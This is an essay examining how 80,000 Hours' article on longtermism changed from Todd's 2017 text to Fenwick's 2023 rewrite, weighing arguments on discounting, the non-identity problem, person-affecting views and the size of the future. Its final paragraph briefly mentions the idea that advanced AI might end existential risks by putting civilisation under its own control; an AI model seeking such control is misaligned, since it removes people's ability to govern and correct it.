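# 80,000 Hours' "Longtermism: the moral significance of future generations"

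## What does the article claim, and how has it changed since 2017?

80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of hours in a working life, is a London non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it in 2011. According to Todd's Penguin Random House author page, he built it from an Oxford student society into an organisation with millions of readers. In October 2017 Todd published an article on its website about the moral importance of future generations. He argued that anyone who wants to help people in general should care most about how the long-term future goes. 80,000 Hours has since retitled the article several times, and in 2023 Cody Fenwick, who writes for the organisation, replaced it with a new text at the same address.

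Longtermism is now the name for the view that improving the prospects of all future generations is among the most important moral priorities. Strong longtermism is the stronger claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) sets out this stronger view in detail. Todd's 2017 claim is close to strong longtermism, but the text now on the site commits 80,000 Hours only to the weaker view.

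An existential risk is a risk of permanently losing civilisation's future potential. Extinction is the obvious case. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) explain in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* that the term also covers a civilisation surviving in a very bad state for a very long time.

Expected value is used to compare actions with uncertain results. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *How important are future generations?* (Todd, 2013) gives an example. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next billion years and then a 1% chance of settling other planets, where it might last 100 trillion years. The expected length of civilisation is 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years, or 10 billion years. An action that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years of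 civilisation, even though it will almost certainly make no difference. Calculations like this account for much of the argument's appeal and much of the suspicion about it.

### The argument in 2017

The 2017 wording survives in a repost on an outside site, Madan. The repost is headed *The value of the distant future*, but that heading may be Madan's own. Todd signed the text and called his claim the "long-term value thesis".

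Todd starts by asking what the reader most values in human civilisation today, such as happiness, people fulfilling their potential, knowledge or art. Whatever the answer, he argues, the future could contain far more of it. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so there could be a great many future generations. If civilisation reaches other planets, each generation could be much larger. Technology and social progress could also make individual lives longer and better. These three factors multiply. To take made-up numbers, a future with a thousand generations, each ten times the size of ours and living twice as well, would hold twenty thousand times the welfare of the present generation. Readers who care more about justice, virtue or artistic achievement can apply the same argument to those, since a bigger and wealthier civilisation could also surpass ours in them.

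Todd concludes that, insofar as you want to make the world better, your "key concern" should be to raise the chance that the future goes well rather than badly. This applies only to the part of a person's motivation that aims at helping others in general. He doesn't deny that people have special obligations to friends and family, or that they may reasonably want their own lives to go well. He also doesn't assume that the future will be good. It could contain far more suffering than the present does, which in his view makes its course more important.

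Todd also argues that the thesis doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximise the sum of happiness minus suffering. He says it needs only the idea that if something is valuable, more of it is better. That assumption is weaker than utilitarianism, but more contentious than it looks. The multiplication works for welfare, because lives can be counted, but less well for justice. A future society might be more just than ours, but it isn't obvious that a just society lasting a million years contains ten thousand times as much justice as one lasting a century, or that someone who cares about justice must think so. The list of values makes the argument look broader than it is, because the enormous numbers come mainly from counting people.

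Todd then considers three objections: the future might not be big, perhaps moral thinking should discount future benefits as economists do, and we may have weaker obligations to people who do not exist yet. He thinks none of these refutes longtermism, but he gives the last some weight because many people hold similar views.

He then asks whether anyone can influence the long-term future, and offers four ways. We can speed up economic growth, whose benefits compound. We can make the end of civilisation more or less likely. We can affect other irreversible changes, such as the rise of a totalitarian government that nobody could overthrow. And if we don't know what to do, we can do research to find out.

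Todd asks whether we can affect the future only after telling readers what their key concern should be. This order is odd, because even if most of the value lies in the future, that gives nobody a reason to act unless something they do can change it. His defence is that the thesis is about what matters most, and that what to do about it is "a further question". He says health and education for people alive now might even turn out to be the best way to help later generations. That is reasonable, but a "key concern" sounds like something to act on, and Todd treats it that way. He says at the start that he won't try to settle the practical consequences, but he ends by recommending work on extinction risk first and research into global priorities alongside it.

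### Where the argument came from

Nick Beckstead had supplied most of the structure four years earlier, in a doctoral thesis at Rutgers University called *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead was then a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours' parent charity. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it.) On August 19, 2013 Todd published a summary of the thesis for 80,000 Hours' readers, with the argument in four steps:

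1. Civilisation might last extremely long, so its future might have extremely great value compared with the present.
2. Some actions today could shape the path civilisation takes, "in not-ridiculously-small ways".
3. Because of the first point, long-term changes to that path outweigh merely short-term ones.
4. So anyone trying to make a difference should judge actions chiefly by how they alter that path.

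In Beckstead's thesis, our ability to influence the future is a premise of the argument, as it should be. In 2017 Todd instead put it after the conclusion, though he referred readers to the thesis for the rigorous version of the argument and used Beckstead's name for it, the "future shaping argument".

Both of Todd's texts also rely on Beckstead's distinction between speed-ups, which get civilisation sooner to wherever it was already going, and path changes, which alter where it goes. Todd counts extinction as a path change. In 2013 he reasoned that it would be very hard to bring progress forward by more than a couple of decades, so a speed-up is worth at most a couple of decades of a better world, which is little compared with the 10,000 years in his example. He added that a speed-up might also cause a path change, if faster economic growth brings a dangerous technology forward by more,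 or less, than it brings forward our ability to manage it.

The two texts give surprisingly different advice. In 2013 Todd concluded that if the argument was right, it was very unclear which cause was best. Broad efforts, such as better education, would help people deal with whatever problems arose, while targeted ones, such as tracking asteroids, were often more neglected. Beckstead had pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the best-known advocate of reducing extinction risk, never argued that this mattered more than other path changes, and Todd called the question unsettled. Even ordinary charity might turn out to be rather good because of its ripple effects. By 2017 he thought that reducing extinction risk was the most pressing path change, and that "we need to get these risks down" before turning to other ways of improving the future. The 2017 article defends that order only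 briefly, on the grounds that extinction would permanently remove the possibility of a good future and that there are neglected, concrete proposals for reducing the risk. Todd left the fuller case to a companion piece, which 80,000 Hours' topic archive on longtermism dates to the same month, October 2017.

Todd's view of his own doubts also changed. In 2013 he counted uncertainty in favour of the argument, because even a small chance that it held would matter a great deal, given the stakes. In 2017 he wrote that uncertainty made him and his colleagues cautious about putting overwhelming value on the future, "even if that's what the raw numbers might imply".

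### Five titles, two texts

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists the article under 2017 as *Why our impact in millions of years could be what most matters*. By September 1, 2020, when 80,000 Hours released the podcast conversation between Koehler and Todd, the episode page linked to the article as "Introducing longtermism". The philosopher Shelly Kagan assigned it in his spring 2021 Yale seminar, *Ethics and the Future*. His reading list gives the title as "Future Generations and Their Moral Significance" and describes the article as a "very brief overview" to read before Ord, Beckstead, and Greaves and MacAskill.

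Todd's last title for the article was *Longtermism: the moral significance of future generations*. The EA Forum's entry on longtermism gives the date as October 2017, but that must be the date of the article, not the title, because the word "longtermism" does not appear in the early text. Todd most likely adopted this title after Kagan's seminar, though no source gives the month.

Throughout these changes, the article kept its opening sentence, which says that most people think we should have some concern for future generations, but that this idea leads to a surprising conclusion. The changes to the rest of the text were modest. A revision from 2020 or later, which also survives in a repost, replaced "long-term value thesis" with "longtermism", raised the number of possible future generations on Earth from 7 million to 21 million, and recommended Ord's book *The Precipice*. It still said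 that the future should be readers' key concern.

The main change came on March 28, 2023, with *Longtermism: a call to protect future generations* (Fenwick, 2023). Fenwick thanks Todd for writing "a previous version of this essay", but more of it is new than that suggests. The article has changed little since. A copy from November 2024 has the same opening, premises and central claim as the text online in September 2026.

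### What the rewrite changed

Fenwick begins with Eunice Newton Foote, a nineteenth-century amateur scientist who filled glass cylinders with different gases and set them in the sun. The cylinder of carbon dioxide grew hotter than the one of ordinary air and took longer to cool, and Foote saw that an atmosphere of the gas would warm the Earth. Fenwick argues that earlier generations should have acted on this, especially by the 1970s, when climate models had become reliable. Anyone who agrees already thinks that people have duties to those who come after them, and there is no obvious reason to care about people a hundred years from now but not those who live later.

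This opening is gentler than Todd's and probably more persuasive, since the reader starts as the person harmed. But it supports less than the essay needs. Foote's discovery and the harm she might have helped avert lie within two centuries of each other, and most moral views can accommodate concern over that span without extending it to millions of years. Fenwick also concedes later that Foote could not have foreseen the demand for fossil fuels.

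The conclusion has softened since 2017. Todd wrote then that your key concern should be the long-term future, while Fenwick writes that improving the prospects of all future generations is "among the most morally important things we can do". Fenwick's claim, unlike Todd's, could be true even if another concern mattered just as much. The difference is a little smaller than the two phrases suggest, because Todd had already described the future as "our key, but not only, moral concern". But he also thought the thesis might prove to be one of effective altruism's most important discoveries, and the current article contains no claim that confident. 80,000 Hours' topic archive still defines longtermism in terms much closer to Todd's, as the view that we should evaluate ways of improving the world "mainly" by their potential long-term impact.

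Fenwick also repairs the order of the argument by making influence a premise again, as in Todd's summary of Beckstead. The case now rests on three premises: we should care how future individuals' lives go, there could be a vast number of them, and we have an opportunity to affect how the long-run future goes. In the list of suggested methods, Fenwick replaces speeding up growth with capacity building, meaning investment in people, money and institutions that could help later. Fenwick separates extinction from "trajectory changes", the other lasting shifts in how good the future is, and is less confident in efforts to bring those about.

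The number of objections has grown from three in 2017 to thirteen in Fenwick's *Longtermism*, going by the headings in the narrated edition. Some of these are old material under new headings. Todd had dealt with total utilitarianism in a paragraph, and his first objection, about the size of the future, has moved into the main argument. In 2017 Todd also replied briefly, after his conclusion, to the worry that nobody can know the distant effects of their actions; Fenwick gives it its own heading and a longer answer. Other objections are new to the article: that our choices change which people get born, that longtermism might justify extreme or unethical acts, and that the whole thing is science fiction. Fenwick also brings back the comparison with Pascal's wager, where a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to demand absurd behaviour. Todd had mentioned a version of it in 2013 and dropped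 it in 2017.

The replies have become slightly more cautious in tone. On discounting, "almost every philosopher who has worked on the issue" has become "most philosophers". Todd thought it better to reject the person-affecting view, which is roughly the idea that ethics is about making people happy, not creating happy people. Fenwick is uncertain but inclined to reject it.

The article then lists ways in which 80,000 Hours may be wrong. Morality may require a strong preference for people who exist now. Reliably affecting the far future may be infeasible. It may be impossible to reduce the risk of extinction below some level, and if that level were as high as 10% a century, the expected future would be far smaller than longtermists suppose. Some consideration nobody has thought of may also change the conclusion. Todd had already admitted in 2017 that there was "a good chance" he had missed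 something crucial. The article now makes clear which findings would count against the view, and Fenwick links to three critical essays.

Fenwick's version keeps a fair amount of Todd's, including his explanation of why economists discount money, almost word for word, and one of his expected-value calculations, now in a footnote and labelled a toy model. Both writers say that, because they are unsure which moral view is right, they care more about the present generation than they would based on the raw numbers alone. Both also reject the idea that people alive today do not matter, which readers have taken from the article since it was first published. Todd called this reading a confusion, and Fenwick says that 80,000 Hours disagrees with the claim that future generations matter "to the total exclusion of the present generation" and would like to see more resources go to fighting disease and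 poverty now.

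## Do people who do not yet exist count as much as people alive today?

Fenwick's first premise, that we should care how future individuals' lives go, relies on an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. Hardly anyone thinks it matters morally that the child didn't exist when the person left the glass. 80,000 Hours adds that a passer-by who noticed the glass would have good reason to pick it up, so the example supports protecting future people as well as not injuring them.

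But the example supports less than longtermists need. Parfit stipulates that this same child would have walked through the wood unharmed if the person had buried the glass safely, so the victim exists either way and is worse off because the glass was left there. Preventing human extinction, by contrast, allows future children to exist at all. Someone could accept a duty to bury the glass and still see nothing sad about a future without children. The example also doesn't show how much the child's claim weighs against the claims of people alive today, since burying glass takes almost no effort. Economists have a standard way of weighing present benefits against future ones.

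### Discounting money and discounting lives

Economists usually reduce the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1% a year, a benefit in 100 years counts for about 37% of the same benefit today, and one in 1,000 years for roughly one part in 20,000.

With money this makes sense. Money invested today earns a return, and people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. Economists often use a formula that Frank Ramsey devised in 1928:

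r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. δ is the rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of people's welfare merely because it comes later. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, an economist should discount future consumption at 2% even when δ is zero. So Fenwick can accept discounting money and object only to a positive δ.

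The choice of δ has large practical effects. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, recalls the dispute between the economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern over how fast to cut carbon emissions. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%, while Stern set it at 0.1%, and only to allow for the yearly chance of human extinction.

Todd and Fenwick both argue that the reasons for discounting money don't apply to welfare, because nobody can invest a good life today and collect a better one later. They add that under a 3% discount rate, one person's suffering today would count as much as that of 16 trillion people in 1,000 years. That figure is close to the 17 trillion that results from reducing the value of welfare by 3% each year, which means dividing 1 by 0.97 a thousand times. Economists more often divide the benefit by 1.03 for each year, which gives about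 7 trillion, but this doesn't weaken the argument because 7 trillion is no easier to accept.

Fenwick also claims that any discount rate would make it "astronomically more important" to save a million people from intense suffering in 1,000 years than in 10,000. This claim is less secure. It is true at 1% a year, but at 0.01% the earlier rescue counts only about two and a half times as much. Over longer periods, even 0.01% greatly reduces how much future people's interests count. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, Oxford University Press, 2025), Stefan Riedener calculates that at that rate our interests outweigh those of people a million years away by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

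A critic of longtermism therefore needs only a very small δ, but has to explain why it should be above zero. Todd quotes Parfit's example of someone who learns, just after turning twenty-one, that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and two people from torture in a hundred. They think we should clearly save the two. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the two together would count for only about 0.82 times as much as the one. Riedener imagines that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. You would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for "tomorrow", so the passage of time doesn't seem to matter in itself.

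In *The Case for Longtermism*, a talk at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in June 2019, Hilary Greaves (2019) agreed that discounting welfare would defeat longtermism. At 1% a year, the next hundred years would outweigh all later time, even if humanity lasted forever. But she thought every moral philosopher who had written on the subject rejected such discounting. Four months later, the same institute published Mogensen's paper, which defends it.

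### Caring more about those closer to us

Mogensen suggests that we may give each generation's welfare a little less weight than that of the one before, without claiming that later people have a lower moral status. He calls this discounting for kinship. He writes that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without thinking that other people are worth less. His reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they depend on his relationship to her and need not apply to other people. Our relationships to later generations might give us similar reasons, which weaken with each step from our children, nieces and nephews to our grandchildren and beyond. The paper's title comes from Stern, who thought this the only ethical argument for a positive δ with any force.

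Parfit had objected that kinship gives us no reason to discount grave harms, and that a discount rate based on it would have to fall over time. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing. In the trolley problem, where you can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, your reasons against diverting it seem stronger if the one is a relative, so family ties appear to matter even when the harm is grave. He takes more seriously the problem that each of us has ties to only some of the people alive today, and we can't discount the descendants of strangers for being more distant relatives than the strangers themselves. In response, he suggests that humanity might have collective reasons to favour its nearer descendants when it decides about something like climate change.

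Some evidence suggests that people's loyalties do weaken in this way. Schubert, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism*, asked Americans to choose between a charity for their compatriots and one for whoever in the world needed help most. The further in the future the beneficiaries would live, the more participants favoured the global charity. Distance in time also weakened people's preference for their own community and family's descendants.

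But no longer favoring one's descendants over strangers doesn't justify treating them as less important than strangers. Riedener thinks this limits every argument from special ties. Future people can't be less closely related to us than a completely unrelated person alive today, and we owe a good deal even to such a person. If a stranger counts for only a hundredth as much as your own child, a quadrillion strangers still count for as much as ten trillion of your children. Arguments from gratitude and friendship have the same limit.

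Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive today. The first is authenticity. He imagines Leah, a Zen teacher who realises she has never really valued Zen, and suggests that something is wrong with a life organised around goods one doesn't appreciate. People in a million years may have friendships, arts and virtues that we can't imagine, so devoting ourselves to those goods would be inauthentic in a similar way. The second is that we can affect such people only very indirectly, so helping them adds less meaning to our lives than helping our contemporaries.

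This may be a good reason not to spend one's life trying to bring about future pleasures we can't imagine. It is much less convincing for suffering, because we can appreciate what is bad about agony without knowing anything else about the sufferer's life. Riedener argues only against strong longtermism, and thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, bases a similar conclusion on rights. He argues that people who will probably exist already have rights against us as "expected persons", but weaker ones than people alive now. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, and he holds that the source of a value is worth more than what derives value from it. If a policy would spare people in two thousand years the worst effects of climate change, he thinks we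 shouldn't reject it for trivial benefits today. But if the money for it could instead feed people who are starving now, and the interests at stake are equally weighty, he thinks the living should come first.

But Floris accepts that future people will have full moral status once they exist, so the child in the wood has it when she steps on the glass. It's hard to see why her wound should count for less because her status was lower when someone dropped the glass a century earlier.

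### The non-identity problem

Almost everything we do changes who will exist in the future, though we have so far assumed that future people are a fixed group whom we can treat well or badly. Each person comes from one egg and one sperm, so a delay at a red light on the way home can be enough for a different child to be conceived.

80,000 Hours illustrates the consequence with a case about nuclear waste. A society can store its waste cheaply, but the waste will then overheat in 200 years and expose 10 million people to radiation that drastically shortens their lives. Or it can store the waste safely by raising taxes slightly. Suppose the taxes change people's behaviour just enough to affect who has children with whom, and when. After 200 years, nobody alive under the safe policy would have existed under the cheap one. The 10 million victims can't say that the safe policy would have been better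 for them, because without the cheap one they would never have been born. As long as their lives are still worth living, the cheap policy seems to have harmed nobody.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Fenwick answers that the society obviously has strong reasons to choose safe storage, so something must be wrong with the idea that an act is bad only if it makes some particular person worse off. That argument doesn't tell us what should replace the idea, and Fenwick admits that the puzzle is unsolved. Floris borrows one suggestion from the philosopher Rahul Kumar, that we owe certain treatment to whoever turns out to live in the future. On this view, the society wrongs the radiation victims by ignoring the claims that anyone in their position would have.

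The nuclear-waste case improves on the broken-glass case because it shows that we can have strong reasons to make the future better even when nobody in particular benefits. But it compares 10 million people who suffer under one policy with a different population that lives in safety under the other, so we can't tell from it whether it would be bad if there were no future people at all.

### Making people happy or making happy people

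Fenwick uses another thought experiment to try to show that it is good for future generations to exist. You are travelling through space when you find a planet of happy, intelligent beings that an asteroid is about to destroy. On any plausible moral view, you should divert the asteroid for their sake, but Fenwick thinks it is a further good that many later generations will get to flourish. It is difficult to separate concern for the beings already alive from concern for their descendants. A cleaner test would be a planet whose inhabitants all live long, happy lives and have no children. Many people would still find that sad, but it is much less obvious that it would be a tragedy on the scale longtermists have in mind.

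People who feel no loss there may hold a person-affecting view, on which adding happy people has no value. In 2017 Todd motivated this view by asking whether it is better to cure a 60-year-old of cancer, so that they live to 80, or to create a new person who will have a good life of 80 years. Most people would help the patient, although the new person would get four times as many years. Fenwick unfortunately dropped this comparison, which is the best short case for this view in either version.

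Even so, choosing the patient suggests only that an extra year for someone who exists is worth more than four years for someone who doesn't yet. New lives could still be worth something, and if they were worth even a thousandth as much as extra life for existing people, a large enough future would still outweigh the present. The person-affecting view blocks the argument completely only if creating a happy person has no value.

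If creating people is morally neutral, then it seems there is nothing wrong with creating someone who will suffer throughout their life and wish they had never been born. Defenders of the view can reply that creating miserable lives is bad while creating happy ones is neutral. Todd objects that it's unclear why the two should differ, and he also thinks this reply faces a worse problem. Suppose you can create either one person with an amazing life or another whose life is barely worth living. If creating a happy person is neutral, you seem to have no reason to prefer the amazing life.

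Todd and Fenwick assume that if each option is neutral, the two must be equally good. But "neutral" might mean that we can't rank creating a happy person against creating nobody, which would still allow one happy life to be better than another. Greaves distinguishes two kinds of person-affecting view. Narrow views don't allow comparisons between futures that contain different people, so they can't rank the amazing life or the safe storage of nuclear waste as better. Wide views allow one set of future people to be better off than another, without counting extra people as a gain. Most philosophers who want a person-affecting view choose a wide one for this reason.

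But Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, argues that treating extra lives as neutral in this sense protects people alive today much less than it seems to. If we can't say whether adding happy people makes the world better or worse, we may also be unable to say that a plan is worse overall when it ruins the lives of existing people but adds enough happy ones. Steele credits the philosopher John Broome with the name "greedy neutrality" for this problem.

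Rejecting the person-affecting view also creates a problem. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare level of 100. Adding another 10 billion people at level 10, whose lives are still worth living, seems to make nothing worse. Moving everyone to level 60 would then surely be an improvement, since total and average welfare would both rise and everyone would be equally well off. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which we would have to call better than the original 10 billion. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. Todd wrote that anyone who thinks it good to create happy people will "need to accept" it, while Fenwick says only that there is a strong argument for it. Fenwick's wording is better, because some theories avoid the conclusion by counting a new life as an improvement only above some higher level of welfare, though these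 theories have strange implications of their own.

Greaves and colleagues concede that on a person-affecting view extinction "would not be so bad", and might even be good. But they argue that people with such views should still be strong longtermists, because we can also affect how well future people live, for example through climate change or the values we build into advanced AI. Greaves also finds that the case for improving the future holds on most theories, whereas the overriding importance of preventing extinction more or less depends on thinking that new happy lives add value in full. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that anyone who thinks it bad to create miserable people has a reason to prevent a future full of them.

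These replies preserve the case for longtermism in general, but not for all of its usual advice. Fenwick trusts work to prevent extinction most, and the person-affecting view removes most of the long-term case for that work.

In *Why I am probably not a longtermist*, one of the critical essays Fenwick recommends, Denise Melchin reaches much the same position without holding a person-affecting view. She cares about people's wellbeing whenever they live, and she thinks creating happy people has some value, but much less than keeping people out of misery. She would rather make the future good than make it long or big. She also doubts that humanity is wonderful enough for its survival to matter so much, given that people commit genocide, let others starve and keep billions of animals in factory farms.

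Melchin isn't sure that the world is improving, either. The usual evidence is the fall in poverty and early death, but people who care about religious faith or loyalty may see decline. Still, she partly shares Todd's view that the future is more worth influencing if it might be terrible. She says she might call herself a longtermist if we could prevent humanity from getting permanently stuck in a world at least as bad as today's. Her disagreement with Fenwick is therefore narrower than her title suggests, and is largely about whether having more people is important.

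Todd and Fenwick give extra weight to the present generation because they are morally uncertain, and so take some account even of views they are inclined to reject. They conclude that we should act as if we have "somewhat greater obligations" to people who are already alive, since many people hold something like a person-affecting view.

It isn't clear that this idea changes anything, although it sounds sensible. Suppose you are 90% sure that creating a good life has no value and 10% sure that it counts in full. If you average the two views by their probability, each future life gets a tenth of its full weight. Greaves and colleagues conservatively estimate that 100 trillion people are still to come, in expectation. Together they would count as much as 10 trillion existing people, more than a thousand times the number alive today. To give the living any real protection, we would need another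 method, such as dividing our time and money between moral views according to how plausible we find them. Fenwick doesn't offer one, and Todd described the question as extremely difficult.

### Would longtermism justify sacrificing people now?

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to support longtermism and is now one of its best-known critics, argues that it could license terrible harm to people alive today for the sake of a glorious future. The worry is understandable. Greaves quotes a passage in which Bostrom estimates that extinction would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives, and reducing it by one in ten million would be worth a billion. Someone who went by this calculation alone would have to approve of an atrocity that killed a billion people if it reduced the risk by more than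 one in ten million.

The dispute is partly about which view Torres is attacking. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* defines longtermism as the claim that influencing the future for the better is "a key moral priority", and notes that environmentalists and the Iroquois constitution showed concern for future generations long before longtermism. *A Harmful Idea*, a critic's reply, calls that description "very misleading". The definition fits the view 80,000 Hours now defends, but it doesn't fit some of what longtermists have written, including Bostrom's calculation.

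80,000 Hours replies that people should do good within limits, such as respecting others' rights and not doing things that seem very wrong by ordinary standards. A longtermist can accept these limits as side constraints, rules that hold whatever the consequences. Fenwick also thinks it "bizarrely pessimistic" to suppose that doing horrible things now is the best way to make the future go well, and says people have little reason to be tempted by the idea.

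The appeal to rights works if rights are absolute. But many people who believe in rights think we may override them when enough is at stake, for example by killing one innocent person to save a million. If the future is as valuable as longtermists say, there could always be enough at stake. Fenwick then has to rely on the claim that atrocities don't work. That is probably true, but plenty of twentieth-century revolutionaries were still tempted to commit them.

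Rights also don't settle whom we should help. A longtermist who never harms anyone might still spend money on preventing extinction when the same money could have saved people from malaria. Fenwick points out that every choice of priorities leaves somebody out, and that preventing catastrophes would also help people alive today. Emma Curran develops the objection in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, another chapter of the Oxford volume. She argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, the view that we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect.

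An example from Greaves helps explain why. You can save Alice's life for certain, or hold a lottery with a million tickets and save the winner's life. You save one life either way, but Alice stands to gain her whole life, while each ticket holder gains only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved. If we compare what each individual stands to gain and refuse to add up tiny chances, we should save Alice. Future people are like the ticket holders, except that there are far more of them. An asteroid defence that cuts the risk of extinction by one in two million gives each of them very little, while a malaria patient may gain decades of life. On this view, we should help the patient first, however many people might live later. But the same reasoning counts against many ordinary safety measures, such as crash barriers, which also give each driver only a tiny chance of avoiding death.

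## How large could the future be, and can anyone change it predictably?

Even if a person born in a million years counts as much as anyone alive, longtermists still have to show that the future could be large and that we can influence it.

80,000 Hours has offered three figures for the size of the future. In 2017, in *The value of the distant future*, Todd noted that the Earth could stay habitable for 600 to 800 million years, which allowed for about 7 million generations at roughly one per century. A later version, reposted by Empirics Asia, raised the figure to 21 million because Todd shortened a generation to about 33 years while keeping the same total number of years. Fenwick now counts people instead, and 8 billion people in each century for 500 million years gives forty quadrillion, or 4 × 10¹⁶.

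Fenwick presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. Humanity would have to last about as long as horseshoe crabs, which have existed almost unchanged for some 445 million years, whereas the average mammal species lasts one or two million. The population would also have to stay near today's level, although demographers' best models project a decline.

On the other hand, the forty quadrillion figure counts only people on Earth. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill also consider space settlement and digital minds. Ten billion people per century for a million years makes 10¹⁴ people. Biological humans spread across the solar system could number 10²⁷, and digital minds across the Milky Way 10⁴⁵. Because these scenarios differ so much in size, the average depends mostly on the largest one. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected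 people, while a 50% chance of no future people only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, but they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ so that the case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios.

### If the danger never passes

Fenwick includes a more modest toy model in a footnote. In it, Todd supposes that civilisation has a 5% chance of lasting 10 million years, or 100,000 centuries. With one generation per century, that gives 5,000 expected generations. He also supposes that thousands of people, working together, have a 55% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. They would then save an expected 0.55 × 0.01 × 5,000 generations, or about 28. At 10 billion people per generation, that is about 280 billion people.

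For civilisation to have a 5% chance of lasting 100,000 centuries at a constant risk of extinction, that risk would have to be about 0.003% per century, and nobody could cut a risk that small by a whole percentage point. Todd must therefore be implicitly assuming that the risk is fairly high now and may later fall to almost nothing. He had acknowledged this in one sentence in 2017, writing that a very long future could come about if civilisation reached a stable state with a low risk of extinction.

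The philosopher David Thorstad asks in *High risk, low reward* what follows if the risk stays high. He starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

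Suppose we cut this century's risk by one percentage point without changing later risks. Surviving this century secures its value and that of everything after it, v/r in total, so the cut is worth 0.01/r centuries. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century carried the same risk, a one-point cut would gain 0.06 centuries. With Todd's 55% chance of success, his thousands of people would save 0.033 generations, or 330 million people. That is still a lot of people, but over 800 times fewer than 280 billion.

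In this model, the more danger we are in, the less important it is to reduce the danger. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses as a source of estimates, were less worried than Ord. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. If we treat those as permanent risks per century, Todd's effort saves about 5.5 billion people at 1% and 920 million at 6%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a parallel result in economics, that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it.

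Thorstad tries several changes to his assumptions that would make the future more valuable. If we could cut the risk in every century from 20% to 2%, we would gain only 45 centuries' worth of value. If civilisation grows until the hundredth century is worth ten thousand times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is still worth less than five present centuries.

Fenwick's concession about an irreducible risk of 10% per century amounts to the same point. On Thorstad's model, that risk leaves an expected future of nine centuries. At 8 billion people per century, that is 72 billion people instead of forty quadrillion.

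### The time of perils

Longtermists who think the risk is high usually reply that it won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned how to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. If we get through it, we may be safe for a very long time.

Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. The table gives his results for a 10% cut in this century's risk (from 20% to 18%), as multiples of the present century's value.

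| Risk per century after the perils | 2 centuries of danger | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life may follow, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving until Monday. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

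The danger might end soon if humanity becomes wiser, as Ord hopes, for instance by acting more as a single community. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as one of those countries has. He thinks the risk needs to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and spend more on safety, which can drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that most of the feared risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that governments may never spend what they ought to. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk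 at only one in 10,000 per century. In "Against Longtermism", another critical essay Fenwick recommends, Eric Schwitzgebel also doubts that ours is a uniquely dangerous time.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage every other risk, because he says it raises too many questions for one paper. That is fair, but it leaves a large gap. The argument is especially relevant to 80,000 Hours, since the people he is arguing with generally think AI is the biggest danger and might also expect it to determine what happens afterwards.

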